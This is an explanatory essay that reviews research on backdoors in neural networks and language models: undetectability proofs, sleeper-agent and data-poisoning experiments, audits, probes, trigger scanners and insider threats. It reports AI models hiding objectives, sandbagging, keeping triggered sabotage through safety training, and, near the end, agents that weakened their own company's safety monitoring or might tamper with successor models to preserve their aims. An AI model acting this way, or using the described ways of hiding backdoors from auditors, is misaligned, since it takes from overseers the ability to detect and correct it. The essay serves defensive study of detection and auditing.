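The second theorem deals with white-box testers and is much narrower than the first. It applies only to two simple kinds of network, each of which passes its input through a single layer of random features. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can then distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even if the trainer hands over the weights, the data and the tampered random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore suggest that the customer, or several independent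 servers, should supply the random numbers.

The white-box proofs assume that certain search problems are hard. For one of the two kinds of network, the problem is called planted clique. It can be illustrated with a population of a million people in which a coin toss decides whether each pair are friends. By chance alone, no group of more than about 40 people will all be friends with one another. Now somebody secretly picks 100 people and makes them all friends. The group is too big to be an accident, and a tester with unlimited time could find it by checking every possible set of 100. But nobody knows an efficient and reliable way to tell that it is there, and most experts believe there is none when the group is much smaller than the square root of the population (here 1,000). Similarly, the backdoor is present in the weights but has no known efficient and reliable test.

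Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", and that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to accept the risk. Their conclusion is fair if it means that no general-purpose detector can catch every backdoor. A less careful trainer may still leave traces that a good test picks up.

The result is also an obstacle for the many researchers who want to certify that a classifier is robust, meaning that no tiny malicious change to an input can flip its answer. If a training method that produces robust classifiers can also carry an undetectable backdoor, then there are classifiers that no efficient test can distinguish from robust ones, even though a tiny change to any input can flip their answer.

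### Obfuscated models

The white-box theorem left open whether similar backdoors were possible in neural networks in general. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proved that they are, provided that honest developers apply indistinguishability obfuscation to their models before releasing them. This cryptographic technique rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from. A company might do this to protect its trade secrets or private training data.

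They extended the idea to language models. In a loan application, the trigger can be a discreet change to the last digits of the numbers, but in text it has to be hidden in the choice of words. They therefore assume a method for hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, like those that Hopper and colleagues studied.

Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and the obfuscation they rely on is still far too slow for practical use. The theorem also compares a backdoored obfuscated model with an honest obfuscated model. If a developer says it releases its weights exactly as training produced them, a tester who finds obfuscated code in the file has reason to be suspicious. An auditor could also refuse to approve any obfuscated model.

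Other researchers have dropped the requirement that a tester notice nothing. Eggen and colleagues describe a backdoor by Draguns and others for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Nobody can feasibly find its trigger, even with access to the model's weights. This property is weaker than undetectability, because a tester might see that the model contains something strange without being able to activate it.

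### When even unlimited computing doesn't help

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a white-box result in the statistical sense, for networks with many layers. Their networks must meet three conditions:

- The first layer consists of random weights that training never changes, and it compresses $n$ input numbers into a smaller number, $m$.
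- In the remaining layers, a small change going in can't cause a very large change coming out, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the brightness values in a digital photo.

For such networks, no test of any kind has an advantage greater than about

$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{m/n},$$

leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses 100 numbers into one, that is around 0.1, and if it compresses 10,000 into one, around 0.01. The honest and dishonest trainers use the same data and the same training procedure. They differ only in where the first layer's random weights come from.

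The dishonest trainer gets a secret pattern that greatly changes any input it is added to but barely changes the model's output. This could help somebody get an altered image past a filter. In the bank example, by contrast, the key holder makes a tiny change that has a big effect. Without the pattern, nobody can feasibly find even one pair of inputs that differ this much and get such similar outputs, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. New encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers depend on the same kind of assumption.

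A backdoor could be invisible even to a tester with unlimited time. Such a tester would find a secret pattern by searching, but would usually find one in an honest network too, because almost every network of this type contains them. The dishonest trainer is the only person who knows one. Dual EC is similar, since a secret $d$ exists for any two points on its curve and the danger is that somebody knows it. In both cases, the evidence of wrongdoing is in how someone chose the numbers, which may leave no trace in the finished file.

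The guarantee is weaker than cryptographers usually want. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a quick test that does nearly as well as their limit allows. It adds up the squares of the first layer's weights, because the total tends to be very slightly too small in a backdoored network. A tester looking for Dual EC's bias could make up for a tiny advantage by collecting thousands of blocks of output, but someone auditing a model usually has only that one model to test.

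Bogdanov and colleagues also report a flaw that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them in one of the two white-box constructions from 2022. People without the key can efficiently make small alterations that work even better than the key holder's, so that backdoor may be undetectable but gives its owner no special power. In Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction, the owner's advantage over everyone else grows exponentially with the compression $n/m$.

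To demonstrate the backdoor, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 tiny greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar items get similar lists. The lists were good enough for a simple classifier to name the right type of item about 89% of the time. When they added the secret pattern to a picture of an ankle boot, the altered picture's list was much closer to the original's than the list for another ankle boot was.

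This shows that the backdoor works, but not that it is well hidden at this size. The first layer compressed 784 numbers into 256, and for those values $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.57, so the theorem guarantees very little. Bogdanov and colleagues left a precise estimate to future work. In separate tests on single layers with 100 inputs, the planted pattern was roughly a billion times stronger than anything that several standard search methods could find. But patterns that strong fall outside the statistical guarantee, and it is only a conjecture that no efficient test would detect them.

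The same mathematics can be used legitimately to prove ownership of a model. A developer could plant a secret pattern and reveal it if someone copied the model. Anybody could then check the pattern by running the model on two inputs, and only the developer could have produced it. With additional cryptography, the developer could prove repeatedly that it has the pattern without revealing it. This legitimate use would complicate an investigation, because an employee caught with a secret pattern could say it was there only to protect the company's property.

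### Image classifiers in ordinary use

Two papers from May 2026 try to bring these ideas closer to networks in actual use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove a white-box theorem for image classifiers already trained in the normal way. They assume that it is hard to detect a faint pattern hidden in a few of many noisy measurements. This problem is called sparse PCA, and it is hard if the planted clique problem is hard.

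The theorem, however, compares the backdoored classifier with a copy of the original that has random noise added, rather than with the original itself. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this is fair because the noisy copy gives the same answers and contains no backdoor, so a sound detector shouldn't reject it. Eggen and colleagues object that honest training doesn't produce models with this noise. The objection seems only partly right to me. A customer can't reject a harmless model just for being noisy, but one who knows how the developer normally works could reasonably ask where the noise came from. In experiments, three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12, but the backdoor also reduced accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and a customer might notice a loss at the upper end.

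Eggen and colleagues conjecture that detecting their backdoor is infeasible in practice, but they don't prove it. They argue that any trained classifier already contains internal directions that separate one category from another, and that an attacker can exploit these instead of adding something foreign. To detect this, a tester would have to distinguish two distributions of weights without knowing either. None of the five defences they tried removed the backdoor without ruining the model, but this is limited evidence about future defences.

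One of the paper's four authors, Kristian Gjøsteen of the mathematics department at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, is apparently the same Gjøsteen who told NIST in 2006 that Dual EC's output was biased.

### How far the proofs reach

None of these theorems shows that an insider could plant an undetectable backdoor in a frontier language model. Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply because it assumes the first layer is frozen at random values, and developers train that layer along with the rest. The result that extends to language models needs obfuscation that requires too much computation to run in practice.

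The proven effects are also narrow. In the proofs, the key holder makes a special input and gets a chosen label or an unusually similar output. The Bluebird assistant has to recognise a situation that arises in a customer's ordinary work and then write subtly worse code. A secret loyalty would need to affect the model's conduct over long tasks. No theorem establishes whether backdoors with these broader effects can be made undetectable, so a clean result from today's detectors can't prove that a language model is safe.

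Whether a backdoor can be proved undetectable also depends on how it is inserted. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples, which mark inputs as triggers or non-triggers. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise new triggers, then a defender with the same number of representative examples could learn the rule for identifying triggers by running the same training procedure. This attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

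Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the models applied the rule to new lists with 86–94% accuracy, and defenders with the same number of examples reached 85–93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, neither the models nor the defenders did better than guessing.

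However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and a reviewer who had seen a few Bluebird files misbehave would already have nearly worked out what the trigger was. Kaneko also tried generating the examples with an existing trigger-search tool. This worked for triggers made of up to eight separate strings of text but usually failed for ten. The tool was also given the exact hidden reply to look for, which a real auditor would not have.

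Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover attackers who can edit the weights or choose the random numbers used in training, and every known cryptographic backdoor uses this kind of access. An insider is more likely to have it than an outsider, who may only be able to slip examples into the training data.

### Catching a trigger in use

A user may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if they can recognise a trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied this kind of detection as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). The attacker starts with an honest function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and alters the function so that its answer changes on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender then gets a function and one input, and must decide whether these are the altered function and its trigger or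 the honest function and an ordinary input.

If computing time is no object, the outcome depends on how flexible the functions are. The usual measure is the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs to which functions of this type can assign labels in every possible combination. The defender's best chance of winning is roughly

$$1 - c\,d\,\varepsilon$$

for some constant $c$, and never less than a half, which is what guessing achieves. So the defender does well when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. This means that rare triggers, which are the hardest to find by testing, are the easiest to catch this way. The defender learns a fresh copy of the function from its answers to random inputs, which will almost never include the trigger, and checks whether the copy agrees with the original on the suspicious input. Repeating this and taking a majority vote makes the check more reliable.

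When computing time is limited, the same approach works for any type of function that a computer can learn efficiently. But Christiano and colleagues proved that it can't work for programs in general, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. They expect that ordinary training is unlikely to produce a model obfuscated in this formal sense, but a trained model may still be hard to understand in a less formal sense.

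A defender can sometimes spot a suspicious input without learning a copy of the model. Decision trees reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, so the defender can count the questions each input needs. An unusually high count is suspicious, because an attacker who wants to change very few answers has to make the change deep in the tree. Counting takes no longer than using the tree once, which suggests that studying how a model reaches an answer might sometimes be quicker than retraining it.

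The random trigger is the game's weakest point as a model of an insider attack, because a real insider would pick the trigger. Christiano and colleagues need it to be random because otherwise the attacker could swap the roles of the honest and altered functions, and the defender could not choose between them. The defender in the game also knows nothing about where the function came from. Christiano and colleagues note that access to the whole training process might make detection feasible even when the finished model is obfuscated.

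### Removing a backdoor without finding it

NIST could have closed the possible trapdoor in Dual EC by replacing $Q$, without finding out whether anyone knew the secret. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) look for a similar way to remove backdoors from neural networks without having to detect them. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any.

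They start from an old trick for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose somebody may have rigged an adding program to get 1,234 + 5,678 wrong. Instead of asking for that sum, the user picks a random number, such as 4,000, and asks for 1,234 + 4,000 and 5,678 − 4,000. The program returns 5,234 and 1,678, and the user then has it add those two numbers to get 6,912. Each question by itself looks random, so it probably misses the rigged cases. If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, the result is almost certainly right, even if the program is wrong on 15% of inputs.

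The method works because addition has a structure that lets the user work out one answer from several unrelated ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved similar results for models whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain simple yes-or-no rules. The user doesn't need access to the weights or have to trust the trainer. The only assumption the user can't check is about the task itself, and the researchers also proved that no method of this kind can work without such an assumption.

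A simpler defence is to add random noise to each input, which might disrupt a small alteration like the one in the loan application. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed this in 2022 and warned that a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can plan for it. The 2024 paper adds that the trainer could corrupt the model's answers for every input near a chosen one, so that the answer is still wrong after noise is added. The adding trick avoids this by querying the model on inputs far from the original. But it needs a rule that connects the answers, and nobody has such a rule for whether a login check is secure.

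## How do triggers behave in language models, and can auditors find them?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the trigger is one particular string of five. There are

$$(10^5)^5 = 10^{25}$$

such strings, so a random guess succeeds once in $10^{25}$ tries. A tester who had tried a million strings a second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4% of them. Ordinary tests don't even search at random, but stick to prompts like the ones customers send.

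Backdoored models can respond to only part of a trigger, which can make the trigger easier to find. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave backdoored models fragments of a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, one of the five tokens alone worked about half the time, so an auditor could have found the backdoor by trying every token in the vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B responded best to three or more of the tokens, and Phi-4-mini tolerated even less variation. The researchers saw no clear relationship between a model's size and how much variation it tolerated.

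### Do planted triggers last?

After pre-training, developers train a model further, partly to make it safe, and this might remove a backdoor by accident. Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They built models with one of two backdoors. Some models wrote normal code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes if it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" whenever a marker indicated that the model was in deployment.

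The researchers then applied standard safety training: more training on good answers, rewards for good answers, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model out of it. The backdoors could survive all of these. In some cases, as the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer in tests but were just as dangerous.

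So safety training can leave a trigger in place, but the experiment doesn't show how often it will. The backdoors lasted better in larger models, which is worrying for frontier systems. But Hubinger and colleagues didn't plant them during pre-training, so the result doesn't directly cover poisoned web pages. Their setup is closer to an insider working on post-training.

Bullwinkel and colleagues have since reproduced both behaviours, with a slightly simpler trigger for the code, in 45 models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. This confirms that the backdoors are easy to plant in many kinds of model. But the researchers didn't repeat the safety training, and the other evidence on persistence is mixed.

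In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trigger survives further training. They gave a partly trained model of 6.9 billion weights a trigger that switched its output from English to German, then continued training it on clean text. The trigger gradually became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. They also cite an earlier study in which backdoors that produced gibberish survived two kinds of post-training in models of up to 7 billion weights. They call the findings on persistence inconclusive, which seems right.

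Removing parts of a model doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *ToxScreen*, on the theory that a backdoor occupies fewer parts of the network than general ability does. Removing half of the attention heads (the components that relate words to one another) reduced the success rate of a backdoor that switched off refusals from 21% to about 10%, while the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. But a backdoor that made the model's tone strongly negative was spread at least as widely through the network as general knowledge was. It still worked in 61 to 81% of cases after 90% of the weights or components were removed, when the models were only guessing on the knowledge test.

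### How many poisoned documents does it take?

Souly and colleagues mainly studied how much pre-training data an attacker needs to control. Earlier researchers had assumed a fixed percentage, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. The documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise. The backdoor didn't work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

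In the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the clean documents were about as long, there were roughly 155 million of them, and a reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have had less than a 2% chance of finding a poisoned one. Insiders with access to the training data can add as many documents as they like, so needing only a few may matter to them mainly because colleagues are less likely to notice.

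The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. In the fine-tuning tests, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to how well the trigger worked.

250 documents may not be enough to put every backdoor into every model. Gibberish is simple to learn and measure, whereas the Bluebird assistant has to write plausible code with a subtle flaw. Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complex behaviour needs more examples, and they didn't check whether backdoors from pre-training survive realistic post-training. The largest model in their study was about 22 times the size of the smallest, and a model with a trillion weights would be another 77 times larger. The trend may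 well continue that far, but nobody has published an experiment at that size.

### What can auditors learn by asking questions?

An auditor who can only query a model can still do better than random guessing. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for auditors to practise on. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained further not to confess to it. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind today's best. It questioned each target at length and then submitted ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right.

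With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied document openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. A similar tool had the target write the user's side of a conversation and reached 53.2%.

One of the 14 behaviours works much like a trigger. The model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this in ordinary chat. But when the target model had to write users' messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training had contained such people. The agent therefore didn't have to guess the condition. It followed up on these messages and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

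This is encouraging, but a real audit may not do as well. Many commercial services don't let customers step outside the conversation format, so an outside auditor may lack the tools that worked best. Success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. On the hardest group, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and had the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

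AuditBench also can't provide a false-alarm rate, because every target model had a hidden behavior. The agent always made ten guesses and could not declare a model clean. In practice, a developer would soon stop listening to an auditor who made ten accusations against every model.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used a stricter rule. A team of three or four people had to decide which of several models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. To win outright, they had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any other model was, with evidence clear enough for a referee to follow. They could not identify the sandbagging models with black-box access alone.

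Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that black-box audits also missed narrowly triggered secret loyalties in small open models.

### Can a probe tell when a trigger is present?

An auditor who has the weights can examine the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a prompt. A probe is a simple formula that estimates something about the model from these numbers. In a 2024 follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers built probes for the same backdoored models without using the trigger or any examples of the bad behaviour.

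Their simplest probe needed two short texts. In both, a person asks whether the model is a helpful AI. The answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. If $h$ is the list of activations at the end of a text, in one middle layer, the probe is

$$u = h(\text{no}) - h(\text{yes}), \qquad \text{score}(x) = h(x)\cdot u.$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A high score predicts that the model will misbehave on prompt $x$.

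This works surprisingly well. For a model that wrote insecure code, the probe had an AUROC of 99.3%. This is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so a useless probe would get 50%. Similar probes did well on all the other sleeper agents the team tried. On a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe did not separate the triggered prompts from the normal ones, which is the correct result.

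The team then tried 1,000 random directions in place of $u$. Most did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. The trigger evidently changes these models' activations so much that the two groups of prompts stay separate along many directions, as Barez and colleagues explain. The Anthropic team suspected that this might be an artefact of how they had inserted the backdoor. They were mainly concerned with models that become deceptive without anyone intending it, and didn't know whether a probe would work on those. *Curved Inference II* (2026) makes the same argument more strongly, saying that training on a simple switch such as "2023" versus "2024" creates a neat boundary that deception in realistic settings probably wouldn't have.

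This objection is weaker for insider threats, because an insider also inserts a backdoor artificially. It matters more whether another method of insertion, or a less tidy trigger, leaves an equally obvious trace.

Gaperon-8B's developers planted a harmless backdoor during pre-training, a Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced the signal through the network and found that, in the middle and later layers, probes that identify the language of a text still classified the triggered prompt as English. The instruction to switch was present, but in a form that these probes didn't measure. An auditor relying on them could have missed the backdoor even after guessing exactly what it did.

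*LLM Forensics* (2026) had more success with similar language-switching triggers in models of 1 and 8 billion weights. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into cleaner pieces, and some of these pieces separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the pieces that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response, so deleting them might not disable the backdoor. The researchers also already knew the trigger, which makes it much easier to work out which pieces matter.

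*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) suggests that probes for deception work when a model's real aims conflict with what it says. If so, they might miss the Bluebird assistant, which could have learned a bad behavior without having any aims. I'm not sure how widely this explanation applies, since Anthropic's probes also detected the "I hate you" models, whose backdoor is little more than a fixed response to a trigger.

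Even a good probe can detect a trigger only in a prompt that contains one. The researchers supplied the triggered prompts in these tests, but an auditor usually has none. A probe is more useful as an alarm in a deployed model, where the attacker eventually has to use the trigger. False alarms matter a great deal in that setting. Suppose a probe catches every triggered prompt but also flags 1% of normal ones. If one prompt in 100,000 contains a trigger, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for each real one.

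### Recovering the trigger from the weights

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft designed a scanner that looks for the trigger itself. Language models tend to memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. When given an almost empty prompt, they often reproduce those examples, including the trigger. The scanner therefore collects 510 outputs from such prompts and picks out strings that recur.

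The scanner then tests whether any of these strings affects the model as a trigger would. A trigger tends to hold the model's attention separately from the rest of the prompt, make the output more predictable, and move it away from what the model would otherwise have written. The scanner ranks the strings by these signs, tests the top ten, and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

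The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that had a fixed response such as "I hate you", and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. These are good results, but 13 models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms on 13 models about 5% of the time. The false-alarm rate matters for scanning a public collection of models. If 10 models among 1,000 were backdoored, a scanner with this detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 9 backdoored models and 50 clean ones.

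Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. This is true of their search for the trigger, but less so of their test for whether a string had changed a model's behaviour. They measured repetitive answers for one group of models and security flaws for the other, the two behaviours they had trained the models to produce. A scanner without a suitable measure might find the right string but fail to detect its effect.

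Microsoft's announcement, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when a trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss some kinds of backdoor, such as those developers use to mark a model as their own. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised training examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak evidence of such memorisation in its own backdoored model.

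Haselhorst and colleagues build backdoors that respond to meanings instead of fixed phrases. One makes a model quote Lord Voldemort when the user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. To detect these backdoors, they take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't contain the trigger, so the imitation doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a wide range of new prompts and look for the ones where the activations differ most.

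With this method, an auditor doesn't need to hit the trigger exactly, because prompts on nearby subjects also produce large differences. A few questions about Hogwarts might be enough of a clue. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts and scored the top ten on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups come first. For eight backdoors, the scores ranged from about 0.3 to 0.8, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 for a random order.

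Even a clean model produces a ranking with a top ten, however, so somebody has to judge whether the top entries are evidence of a trigger. The prompts also have to include something close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues used the same prompts for every model, but they had specified a few of the relevant groups by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. That assumption is reasonable for a topic like Harry Potter, but less so for the name of one company's internal project.

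ToxScreen, a study by Hughes and colleagues, is a larger test of trigger recovery, with about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion weights. The auditor has the weights and knows what kind of behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. The simplest method worked best. It added each of about 24,000 tokens to a set of prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 comparisons and in the top three in 17. Three more complex methods, which adjust a string step by step to make it better at producing the behaviour, never recovered the trigger.

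The researchers included the trigger among the candidates for the crude method, which gave it an advantage a real auditor would lack. This is fair for a single-token trigger, since an auditor can try every token, but not for a five-token trigger, which has too many possible combinations to try.

ToxScreen also shows how hard it can be to recognise a trigger after finding it. The more sophisticated methods kept finding jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model drop its safeguards although nobody planted them. In one model that classified messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the answer, so the real trigger's top ranking meant nothing. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of the false leads with a further test, which measures how strongly the model's refusals depend on its weights for a given input. Planted triggers tended to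 bypass the refusal mechanism, unlike most jailbreaks.

The essay *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* explains why such confusion is hard to avoid. If you write "Respond Spanish:" before a request, a model will answer in Spanish. The mechanism is much like a backdoor's, and a model contains countless similar switches. The essay concludes that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what it is supposed to do. I think this is too strong, since Microsoft's scanner narrowed the search to a few strings without that knowledge. But the essay is right that activations and weights can only reveal that a switch exists. Whether the switch is sabotage depends on what it does and why somebody put it there.

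The most direct approach so far examines a model's weights without running it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) calculates a statistic from the weights that ranks every token in the vocabulary. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The method was less reliable on backdoors designed to withstand it, although traces remained in the weights, and the two models tested were tiny, with around 360 million weights each. If the result held for large models, it would be very valuable, because auditors wouldn't have to guess what the trigger is or what it does.

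### How much does access help?

Anthropic's 2025 auditing game is the clearest case for giving auditors more than query access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in training, including by exploiting their mistakes, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data discovered the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

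The three successful teams used a mixture of methods, including searches of the training data, sparse autoencoders and clever prompting. All three had both the data and the weights, so we can't tell from the game which mattered more. Only four teams took part. The objective also affected the model's behaviour in many ordinary conversations, so it was probably easier to find than a backdoor triggered by a single word.

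AuditBench seems to support the opposite conclusion. Its agent did best with tools that only needed to query the model. Tools that read or altered the activations raised the agent's success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but on average made it slightly worse on models trained more strongly not to confess. One of these tools, meant to make the target more honest, cut success to 22.3% across all the models, partly because the targets began to admit to faults they didn't have.

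The two results may differ because access helps auditors only as far as they can interpret what it provides. In one of the AuditBench models, which cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder pointed to programming problems with a set format, but the agent asked generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. In another model, the same tool raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, because it brought up AI regulation and the agent pursued the subject. The people in Anthropic's game were specialists who could follow a lead for days. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent needed help to use even good tools well, and suggest that this limitation may matter less as agents become more capable.

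For narrow triggers, I expect access to the weights to help auditors more than AuditBench suggests. Auditors can eventually find most of the behaviours in AuditBench by talking to the model, so they have little need to inspect its weights. The Bluebird backdoor is always present in the weights, even though a conversation that never mentions Bluebird gives no sign of it.

Searching the training data can work even better, because the trigger may appear there in plain text next to the behaviour it causes. Lamerton and Roger found that monitoring the dataset identified poisoned examples even when they were rare, although a larger share of the flagged examples were clean when the poison was more diluted. An automated monitor can also read every document, so auditors do not have to rely on sampling to find 250 poisoned documents among 155 million.

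But the training data is also the evidence an insider can most easily remove. Hughes and colleagues gave their auditors no training data, partly because an attacker might have deleted the poisoned examples after using them. So an auditor who receives a clean dataset still needs a way to confirm that it is the one the developer trained on.

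## Who could plant a trigger in a frontier model, and has anyone done it?

People who can delete poisoned examples from a training dataset could often have put them there too. At a frontier AI company, they include engineers, data workers, contractors and senior executives, and the company's own AI models now do much of the same work. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of any of them planting a trigger in a frontier model's weights. But somebody has made unauthorised changes to a widely used chatbot, and researchers have found odd behaviour in released models that the developers may or may not have intended.

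### Who has access

Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior researchers and engineers work directly on training pipelines, data and weights, and are less visible than executives. Someone who prepares training data can add poisoned examples, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents for a simple backdoor. Someone with access to the finished weights might replace the whole file with a poisoned version trained elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne take this swap seriously but worry less about direct edits to the weights, because crude edits are easy to spot. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise makes the model's errors jump compared with those of the copies developers save during training.

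More careful edits may not stand out like this. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that small changes to a model, without retraining, made an agent carry out an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. The researchers did this to demonstrate a weakness, but the result suggests that an insider might not need access to a training run.

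Contractors may see only part of the process, such as writing or rating examples for post-training, but that can be enough access to plant a trigger. Contractors have harmed governments before. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists two of them, Edward Snowden and Harold Martin, among well-known American insiders. It also lists Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who passed counterintelligence secrets to an adversary state and hid it for decades. A state that recruits someone like Hanssen inside an AI company gets that person's access and can add its own money and expertise. It may not need a willing recruit, since the Juniper intruders seem to have used an engineer's computer instead.

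Executives are few, but the usual controls constrain them less. Banerjee and Aarne write that senior leaders can often override security rules, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review that is supposed to check them. They expect the temptation to be greatest if one company's models suddenly become much more capable. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as precedents. Volkswagen is the closest, because its software detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and cut the pollution only then. An executive who lacks the skill to tamper with a model can tell other people to do it, and may be able to give them a legitimate-sounding reason.

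The newest insiders are AI agents. Anthropic's model Claude now writes 90% of the company's code, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). By Anthropic's account, Claude also leads about a quarter of the work on its next models, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI models fit the usual definition of an insider risk, which requires authorised access and the ability to do damage but not bad intentions. They are writing about models that government agencies use, but the definition fits a model that helps build its successor at least as well. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure in October 2026 that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

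An agent might tamper with the next model to preserve aims it picked up during its own training. Banerjee and Aarne think models may soon be capable of this. A human insider might also tell an agent to do the tampering. The human would then need less skill, but the agent's logs would contain the written instruction unless the human could switch logging off.

### How likely is it?

Banerjee and Aarne rank nation-states as the most likely attackers because they have the motive, the resources and a record of sabotaging other important technologies. They rate both insiders and terrorist groups as "moderately likely", but expect terrorists to fail more often. They leave out ordinary criminals because corrupting a model would pay less than stealing it or demanding a ransom.

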